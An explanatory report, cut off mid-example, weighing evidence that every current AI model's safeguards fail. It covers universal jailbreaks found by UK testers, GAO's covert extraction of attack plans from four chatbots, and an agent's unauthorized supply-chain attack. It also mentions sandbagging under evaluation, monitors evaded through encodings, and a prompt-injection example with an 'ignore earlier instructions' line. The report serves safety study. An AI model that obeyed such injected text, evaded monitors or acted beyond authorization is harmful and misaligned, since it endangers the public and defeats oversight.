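# Is any AI model fully safe? The evidence that every current model fails in some way

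## What the claim says and what counts as a failure

The developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build in limits. A model should refuse, for instance, to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The claim that no AI model is fully safe means that these limits fail in at least some circumstances in every model now on offer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, holds roughly this view. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) says that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others have found that nobody can fully secure an AI system. The NIST report on GAO's reference list, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible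 without additional assumptions".

The general claim emerged in 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to build strings of text that got past the safeguards of small open models. The strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose inner workings the researchers could not see. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

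### How a model learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pre-training. That text includes a good deal of objectionable material, as Zou and colleagues point out, so the model picks up dangerous knowledge too.

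The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples and on people's ratings of the model's answers. Part of it is safety training, in which the developer rewards refusals of harmful requests until a refusal becomes the most probable continuation. This works well on plain requests, but it makes harmful answers less likely without reliably removing the knowledge behind them. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material, but Vassilev and colleagues report that others then extracted it. Safety training also covers only a sample of the ways people can ask for something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of harmful requests that succeeded after a simple rewording.

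### The model and the system around it

Developers therefore also add safeguards outside the model. (A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the model, meant to stop it from giving harmful help or acting harmfully.) Separate programs called classifiers screen prompts and answers and block those they flag as harmful. Staff can monitor logs, suspend accounts, ask for proof of identity or cap the number of queries. Anthropic used a softer measure than blocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how queries on some risky topics went to a less capable model, which answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the rerouted queries were harmless.

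Customers therefore use a system with a model inside it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. If a jailbreak fails against Fable 5.2, a classifier may have stopped it, in which case the result is weak evidence about the underlying model.

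The difference matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the download does not include the outer layers. Saad Hossain, who led a study of such models, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a model stays safe once someone modifies it.

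Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. If the model complies with one disguised request in 100 and a classifier misses one in 100, independent failures would let one in 10,000 past both. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If the disguises that fool the model also fool the classifier, the true figure could be close to one in 100.

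*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack on the whole system as successful only if it gets past the monitor and the model's answer is harmful when judged against the original request. Some attacks disguise the request so heavily that the model no longer gives a harmful answer, and these do not count.

### Four readings of the claim

People use "no model is fully safe" to mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

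On the broadest reading of the claim, the any-input reading, a model fails if any input can make it produce a forbidden output. A single example is enough to show this. The attack by Zou and colleagues worked on up to 84% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but on only 2.1% of those to Claude. Claude still failed on this reading, because the attack produced behaviour that the model otherwise never showed.

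A universal jailbreak is more serious because one method works across a whole category of harm, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated that $24 was enough to find one that gets the model Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks.

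Under both of these readings, a model can fail even if its answers are useless. A jailbroken answer can be wrong, or no better than search engine results. Researchers call the help that a model adds beyond existing tools "uplift". Under the practical-help reading, a model fails if it gives a person of modest skill dangerous help that would work in the real world. GAO tried to test something close to this in spring 2026. Its investigators used common techniques for getting round safeguards and obtained an attack plan from each of the four most used chatbots in under 12 hours. They then checked with experts and by other means that the information was viable, and published the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

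Finally, a model can act against its instructions with no attacker present. This mainly concerns agents, which are models that take actions with tools, such as running code. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an examination of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had authorized. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people later install.

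A universal jailbreak implies an any-input failure, but otherwise a model can fail under one reading without failing under another. A patient person might get practical help through a series of small one-off tricks, without a universal jailbreak. A classifier that screens users' chemistry questions doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer on its own initiative. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, is hard to classify because the user is innocent but an attacker is still involved.

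### What an attack success rate measures

Testers look for these failures by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They often sum up the result as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually gets answered, rather than the share of attacks that work, so it depends heavily on how many tries the attacker has. In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31% against the same model, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. If a model answers a harmful request on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

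Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating requests without altering them. They took 160 requests from an earlier study and drew 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful jailbreak. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

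A high success rate on these requests is less damning than it looks, because it partly reflects the model answering harmless questions. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were fine.

The judge that decides what counts as a success, often another AI model, adds errors of its own. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

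TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two systems both truly fail on half of all requests. If an automated judge flags 90% of the first system's failures and 30% of its safe answers, that system's measured failure rate is 60%. If the judge flags 76% of the second system's failures and 16% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the second system looks clearly safer. For reasons like these, failure rates from different studies are seldom comparable. A single successful attack that an expert has checked raises none of these problems, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof".

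### What tests can and cannot settle

One successful attack shows that a model is not fully safe, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the same point about computer security in general. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation lets them declare an arbitrary system secure. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. No number of years without incident can disprove the claim that a thief will one day guess it.

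Under the any-input reading, a model is fully safe only if no input makes it fail, and testers can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of just 20 tokens. FAR.AI's testers ran several hundred thousand prompts, which is a large effort by the standards of the field. And because a model's choice of words is partly random, a prompt that didn't elicit an unsafe response today may elicit one tomorrow.

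Only a proof could refute the claim on this reading. Engineers do prove properties of some software in avionics and cryptography, but Vassilev and colleagues say the method is very expensive and needs more research before it can handle today's large models. The one trivial exception is a program that refuses everything, which is perfectly safe on the any-input reading but useless. "Fully safe" therefore has to mean "fully safe while still useful". Making a model safer usually leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses in exchange for a wider safety margin.

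Herley considers it a weakness in a claim if nothing could refute it, and that seems right here. If no test result could refute the any-input reading, it can't help anyone choose between models. FAR.AI writes in its announcement that "Every frontier AI model has a price to break" (a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time). Its test found no such price for two of the four models, and FAR.AI estimated only that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000. This doesn't refute the general statement, which also covers attacks that nobody has found yet, but the useful information is the difference between $24 and $14,000.

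The other three readings are open to testing once the testers fix their terms in advance.

| Reading | What testers fix in advance | What would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal jailbreak | The requests, the share that must succeed, the attacker's budget | No method reaches that share within the budget |
| Practical help | The attacker's skill, the task, the time allowed | People with the model do no better than people without it |
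| No attacker | The tasks, the tools, the instructions | Violations are absent, or rarer than a stated rate |

Under the no-attacker reading, if an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs point to a rate under one in 1,000, but a service that handles a million tasks a day could still see up to 1,000 violations daily. The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble real use, which is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging.

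Herley also describes a drawback of fixing the terms. A system can meet every stated goal and still fail because an attacker tries something outside the assumptions that nobody had considered. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about AI tests, which may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" would find. FAR.AI calls its own result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute asks developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can invalidate a result that was sound on the day of release. Vassilev and colleagues still think that testing before release is worth doing, because it can close off many lines of attack and make a successful one harder than would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt.

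## British government tests that broke every system

Britain's AI Security Institute has been attacking the safeguards of leading models since soon after its founding in 2023. At first, the safeguards were easy to break. In results published in May 2024, basic jailbreaks on four models produced harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

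In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. Its testers wrote that they had found universal jailbreaks "for every single system we've tested to date". That is a much stronger result than showing that each system fails on at least one input.

### Which systems, and with what access

The overview draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. That count covers all of the AI Security Institute's work, including tests of models' biology knowledge and hacking ability. The Institute doesn't say how many systems' safeguards it attacked, so "every system" could mean all 30 or more, or far fewer. It also doesn't name the models or companies, though in 2024 it listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers it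 had worked with.

The UK AI Security Institute defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across "a range of malicious requests for a given model". Unlike FAR.AI, it sets no numerical threshold. It reports that the attacks it found extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have provided it. Xander Davies, whose team at the Institute carries out the attacks, defines a universal jailbreak more practically in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), as a recipe that someone can rely on throughout a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model, not just to get a single toxic reply.

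The UK AI Security Institute's blog post announcing the results, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes the jailbreaks more broadly, as working across a range of harmful request categories. The published timings don't show that a single method unlocks biology, hacking and fraud alike, as this wording would suggest. Each timing covers one category, and timings for the same model differ enormously between categories.

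The testers had far more access than customers do. They queried models directly through an API (a connection for software), sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards that differed from the public version's. Some developers gave them additional access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that from May 2025, testers of its biological safeguards could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also gave them its internal policies and versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar arrangements, including direct access to classifier scores.

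This kind of access speeds up an attack. Testers with an unprotected version of the model can work out an attack on it, then refine that attack against one layer of defence after another. They can also judge a jailbroken answer by comparing it with the unprotected model's full answer. With classifier scores, they can see whether a failed attempt came close, whereas an outsider sees only that it failed.

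### Ten minutes and seven hours

The Institute's main evidence of progress is a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Against the older system, Model A, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The newer system, Model B, took more than seven hours to break, roughly 40 times as long, and required a complex new attack that succeeded 89% of the time.

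The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that "huge strides are being made" but acknowledges that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The UK AI Security Institute attributes this progress to extra layers of protection, including new kinds of safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

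Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, however. The Institute doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether Model B replaced Model A or came from a more careful company. The PDF edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a recent model from a company with weaker safeguards, which testers broke in 30 minutes on biological misuse. Choosing that model for the comparison with Model A would have shown a threefold rise in the time needed.

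The same edition gives times for different types of request and for open-weight models. Davies gives the missing figure for the stronger company, which is about five hours.

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release date (biological misuse) | Model A: 10 minutes | Model B: over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Company (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
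| Type of request (same model) | Non-biological: 10 minutes | Biological: 5 hours | 30 |
| Access to the weights | Open-weight: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours | 15 |

The gap between types of request is perhaps the most telling, because it appears within a single model. The developer had protected the model strongly against one kind of misuse but left it about as vulnerable to others as Model A had been. Some classifiers detect only a particular category of harm, and the Institute suggests that categories with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Even within a category, protection was incomplete, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

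Davies thinks this unevenness explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions. A company can truthfully call a new model robust after testing it on biological misuse, and within days people post toxic answers they got from it on another subject.

### What expert time measures

Success rates are of little use for ranking systems that all eventually break. The time an expert needs to break each one is a better guide, because it gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

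The 40-fold figure compares two different activities. The 10 minutes for Model A cover finding and applying an attack somebody else had discovered, but not the time the discoverer spent on it. The seven hours for Model B include inventing the attack. If that attack had leaked, the next person might have needed only minutes, at least until the developer blocked it. Expert time is therefore a better guide to the effort needed by the first person to break a system than by those who copy the method.

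The times also depend on the attacker's skill. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. According to Davies, each advance by the defenders has led his team to devise more sophisticated attacks. A model that the team can break in five hours today might have taken them much longer two years ago, so the times may understate how far the best safeguards have improved. Luck also affects how long it takes to find a new attack, and the Institute gives a single time for each system rather than a range.

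The hours an attack takes to develop also don't measure the risk of getting caught. OpenAI reports that by the end of the 2025 tests of its biological safeguards, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings in the moderation system. An ordinary user who tried this would probably be banned, but the Institute's testers could continue because OpenAI had disabled the bans. The finished attacks evaded the moderation system, so someone who received one would be less likely to get caught than the person who developed it.

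Automation may make expert hours an even less useful measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so computing power can replace some of a specialist's work.

The percentages for Models A and B measure how often the model complied. The Institute warns that they don't show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. In a separate experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This suggests that the help safeguards are meant to block can be useful, though the experiment assessed written plans and did not test jailbroken models.

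### Why the improvement may not last

Davies is glad of the progress, and says that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to break. When he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to become hard to trick because they would understand when someone was trying to misuse them. His main reservation is that he has seen no sign that this accounts for most of the improvement.

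The evidence he cites comes from a public contest that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted the contestants' attacks. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). One contest with one measure of capability isn't conclusive, and the comparison mixes models from different companies. Still, a relationship this weak probably doesn't explain a 40-fold difference in effort. The Institute also suggests that capability could make things worse, because a strong model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read. A user could then hold a forbidden conversation without the monitor detecting it.

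If the gains come from targeted spending, as Davies argues, a company can choose not to pay for them, or to pay only for some products and some types of harm. Davies says "we're a long way from cracking" the problem, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever determined people are trying.

The Institute still thinks slowing attackers down is worthwhile. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies' models have today will later appear in cheaper models with weaker protection. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can give governments and others time to prepare before that happens. On this view, a safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it holds long enough.

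### The record in 2026

The Institute had not published a second edition of its overview by late October 2026. Some of its later results appear in OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests at release. These results concern cyber misuse, so they don't show whether the trend in biology continued. The Institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI reports that the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check whether the final version was effective because of an error in the configuration OpenAI provided. In the earlier comparison, non-biological requests had taken only 10 minutes. That figure may not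 refer to cyber misuse, but the difference is consistent with OpenAI having extended serious protection beyond biology.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics processors to search for attacks on it. The best universal jailbreak from that search let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After further changes, the figure for that attack fell to zero. Yet the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Its testers could again read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, and the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

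FAR.AI, however, found no universal jailbreak for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest version), in the test it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI had worked on the Institute's reported jailbreaks before launch and the two teams used different attacks.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, is more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to carry out the task. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and the company added protections against them. OpenAI still thinks it likely that some universal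 jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning.

Neither the card's section on jailbreak testing nor the red-team posts that the AI Security Institute published up to late November include a jailbreak test of Astra by the Institute. Its posts on Astra and other recent models cover topics such as cheating and sabotage. Published results up to GPT-5.6 therefore support the claim that the Institute has broken every system, but no public test shows whether the claim holds for Astra.

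### Which models the finding covers

The Institute chose models at the frontier of capability that companies were likely to deploy where the stakes are high, and added some open-source models to get a wider view. Because this was not a random sample, the results don't support a statistical estimate of how many systems in the wider field would have held out. If the Institute had picked 30 systems at random from a large field and broken all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10 systems in that field would have held out.

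This selection weakens the claim that every model fails less than it might seem. The sample included systems with some of the strongest safeguards available, and a company that has spent little on protection is unlikely to have done better. The deepest tests, though, depend on companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and reliant on tools and details that aren't public. Microsoft's agreement with the Institute, which covers safeguard testing, dates only from May 2026.

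The safeguards on Chinese models are harder to judge, because the AI Security Institute's July 2026 assessments of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro measured how good the models were at hacking rather than how well they resisted misuse. The institute had earlier found that, for open-weight models in general, removing the trained refusals takes few resources and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

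The Institute judges a jailbreak partly by comparing its results with those of an equally capable model without safeguards. If that model knows nothing useful about a weapon, an attacker gains little by getting past the refusals. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing harmful documents from its training data. In October 2026 the Institute reported a test of this filtering on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but its effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

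## Covert American tests of four chatbots

The British testers had the companies' consent, and OpenAI switched off its account bans for them. Investigators from GAO, the US congressional watchdog, had no such help when they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes them as posing as ordinary users. They therefore faced the same defences as the public, including the chance of losing an account halfway through.

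Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, requested the work. GAO finished its report, GAO-27-108814, on 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

### How the tests ran

After talking to experts, GAO's staff chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb attack meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. They also randomly assigned each platform a letter from A to D, its only name in the published results. Investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

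All four chatbots produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The investigators' prompts first triggered each platform's safeguards, which GAO lists as refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators then got past them with techniques that GAO calls common but does not describe. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one platform at first refused to give detailed instructions for the bomb but later supplied them.

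Some safeguards worked too late. One platform locked GAO's account only after providing the information, and another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by MS NOW. A late suspension can still alert the company to a dangerous user, but the user already has the answer. Bans may stop people who spend hours developing a universal jailbreak, but GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each platform and got it before any ban could stop them.

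According to GAO's written account, the chatbots' safeguards triggered at first and then gave way. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the safeguards "didn't work", as quoted in *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated comparison of news coverage. Both descriptions are accurate, but the written account is more informative. Every platform recognised at least some of the requests as dangerous, so the weakness was how easily a user could get round the safeguards.

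The 12 hours are not comparable with the British institute's expert hours, because GAO timed how long it took to get a finished plan, while the institute timed the search for a method that would work on many requests. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### How GAO judged the plans

Because GAO couldn't carry out the plans to test them, its staff worked out with experts which parts they could safely check, and checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News reports that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. The investigators also visited sites, where they found mistakes. One plan had put roads in the wrong place, Mascaro reports, and at another site high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

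GAO nevertheless judged all four plans viable, though its report words this finding more strongly in some places than in others. The summary opens by describing "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", a fairly modest standard that a good road map could meet. The table of results goes further and records that, for every platform, GAO could verify that the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". Expert review can support the first statement well, but the second is harder to establish from a review of selected parts, because a plan can fail at a step that nobody was able to check.

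The errors matter here too, because novices, whom chatbots supposedly help most, are more likely to trust the map. An experienced attacker would notice a misplaced road on a first visit.

### What one run per platform can show

GAO succeeded once on each platform, which shows that all four can fail but not how often they do. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Treating the four platforms as interchangeable raises that lower bound only to 47%, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05.

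Even if GAO had named the platforms, readers could not use the results to rank them. GAO tested each platform with only one scenario, so a difference between platforms A and C, for example, could come from the models or from the subject matter. Random assignment did prevent the investigators from giving an easier scenario to a company they expected to do badly.

Raw Story reports that GAO withheld its methods and which chatbot each letter stands for, to avoid helping would-be attackers. That is a good reason, but outsiders have little to check as a result. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic wrote in its reply that it could not verify them.

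In its letter, which Mascaro quotes, Anthropic did not contest that persistent testers who lie about their reasons can extract harmful material, and added that "we take the finding seriously". OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. It also objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and comes under different moderation rules. The objection is fair, since an anonymous free user might meet stricter controls. But a subscription is a small obstacle for someone planning an attack, although the payment may help police find them afterwards.

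Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, which was also true of its competitors by the time the report came out. The tests took place in April according to ABC News, or May according to Raw Story, before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-5.6 in July. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since. The tests therefore can't show how easily the same techniques would work on the chatbots people were using in November. But companies release new models every few months and this audit took from December 2025 to October 2026, so a covert government test of this kind will nearly always cover models that companies have already replaced. Walsh's conclusion that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous goes a little beyond what his team tested.

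### Ten chatbots and undisguised requests

A few months before GAO's tests, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran simpler ones. Their researchers created accounts in which they posed as 13-year-old boys, and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The ten included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but not Grok. The researchers signalled an interest in violence such as school shootings, knife attacks and political assassinations, and then asked for help.

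SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave actionable help with planning violent attacks across hundreds of tests. DeepSeek's chatbot ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Another chatbot encouraged violence in seven cases, according to CCDH's report *Killer Apps*, as cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

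The two exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI, which refused most of the time. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Refusing and discouraging are separate measures, so Claude may simply have refused in the other 24%.

CCDH set a lower bar than GAO, since it could count an answer as actionable even if the answer fell short of a full plan. Much of what the boys asked for would be unremarkable from somebody else, such as a hunter asking about rifles. The answers were failures because the user had already given the chatbot signs of what he wanted the information for.

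Even ten chatbots are a small part of the market. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist activity, tested more than 130 models. Testing many models matters because a person refused by one chatbot can try another. When many models can do a task, the public's protection depends largely on the one with the weakest safeguards.

### Why a plain request and a bypass are different failures

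CCDH's testers made little effort to hide their intent. GAO's testers probably did hide theirs, judging by Anthropic's remark about misrepresented purposes, so a chatbot that failed GAO's tests may have been deceived about the user's intent, which is less likely for one that failed CCDH's.

When a chatbot helps a boy who has hinted at a school shooting, the evidence of danger is already in the conversation. The chatbot may have judged each question separately, or its developer may never have trained it on conversations where the danger builds up over several messages. A company can fix much of this with ordinary work, by writing more such conversations, training the model on them, and measuring whether the failure rate falls. Claude's results suggest that a large improvement was already possible in 2025.

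In a bypass, the model refuses the plain request, and the user changes it until the model no longer refuses. The developer then faces an opponent who can react to each fix, as well as honest users who look the same as the disguised attackers. If an attacker claims to be a safety engineer, a model that refuses everyone making that claim will also refuse real safety engineers. Refusing people who openly say they are attackers doesn't cause this over-refusal.

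The two defences also stop different people. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, worries about users who move "within minutes" from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan, according to IBTimes UK. A refusal or an attempt to talk the person down might interrupt that, but it is unlikely to stop someone prepared to spend hours looking for a way round it.

A model's results on plain requests are a poor guide to how well it resists a bypass. Claude did best of the ten in CCDH's test, yet it was one of the four platforms that gave GAO a plan. ChatGPT and Gemini seem to show the opposite pattern. They were among the eight that helped the supposed teenagers, but a few months later both showed some resistance to GAO. Their developers may have tightened the safeguards in between. Another explanation is that bomb-making instructions are forbidden for nearly every chatbot, whereas questions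 about places and rifles become suspicious only in context.

### How much a failure adds to what is already public

GAO acknowledges that the information it obtained "wasn't new". It says the danger is how quickly the platforms combined that information into viable plans, which took hours rather than weeks or months. According to Raw Story, the companies replied that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material.

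They are right that the comparison is missing. To make it, researchers would have to give the same planning task to three groups of similar people and have experts grade the results without knowing who had used what. The first group would have only the internet. The second would also have a chatbot as the public gets it, and the third the same chatbot with its safeguards removed. Call the shares that produce a viable plan *a*, *b* and *c*. Then

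- *c* − *a* is the uplift the model could give,
- *c* − *b* is the part of it that the safeguards prevent, and
- *b* − *a* is the part that gets through.

GAO's tests bear only on how many people succeed with a chatbot's help. Suppose that 60% do. If 55% would succeed with the internet alone, the failure of the safeguards adds 5 percentage points, and a company could reasonably put its effort elsewhere. If only 10% would succeed with the internet alone, it adds 50 points. GAO's results fit either case. The figure of weeks or months is relevant to the success rate with the internet alone, but without a control group it is only an estimate.

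The British institute's experiment on virus protocols did have an internet-only group. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model. If one in ten people would succeed with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with a model. But that was a specialised laboratory task, where a novice may not know what to search for. The gain could be smaller for an attack that relies on maps, event listings and shop-bought equipment, which anyone can look up.

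The chatbots' answers could help an attacker even if all the information is already online. Someone using a search engine has to find the relevant pages, resolve the contradictions and fit the result to a particular place, and the platforms GAO tested did that work for the user. Cutting the planning from weeks to hours could produce more attacks if would-be attackers tend to give up at that stage. It would matter less if they usually fail later, while obtaining materials or avoiding the police, although ABC News reports that both platforms in the bomb scenario also gave advice on evading detection by law enforcement.

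Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. These cases show that people with violent aims use chatbots, but we can't know whether the shootings would have happened without them. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans hearings on AI risks. She told reporters that without action by Congress, an AI-planned attack is a question of "when, not if". GAO's evidence supports her view that the safeguards can be bypassed, but it doesn't show how many attacks better safeguards would prevent.

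## Public contests to make AI agents break their rules

GAO's investigators and CCDH's researchers typed their own requests. An agent that can read email, browse the web or run code also takes in text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. These instructions, known as prompt injections, can make the agent work for the attacker without the user noticing. Much of the public evidence on how often this works comes from two contests in which Gray Swan, a security company, paid members of the public to attack agents running on leading models.

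### How hidden text takes over an agent

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a harmless example from recruitment software in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

1. The software starts a prompt with the recruiter's instruction, which is to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements.
2. It pastes in the CV. The candidate has added a hidden line telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and approve the CV for an interview.
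3. The model receives the instruction and the CV as a single run of tokens and predicts what comes next.
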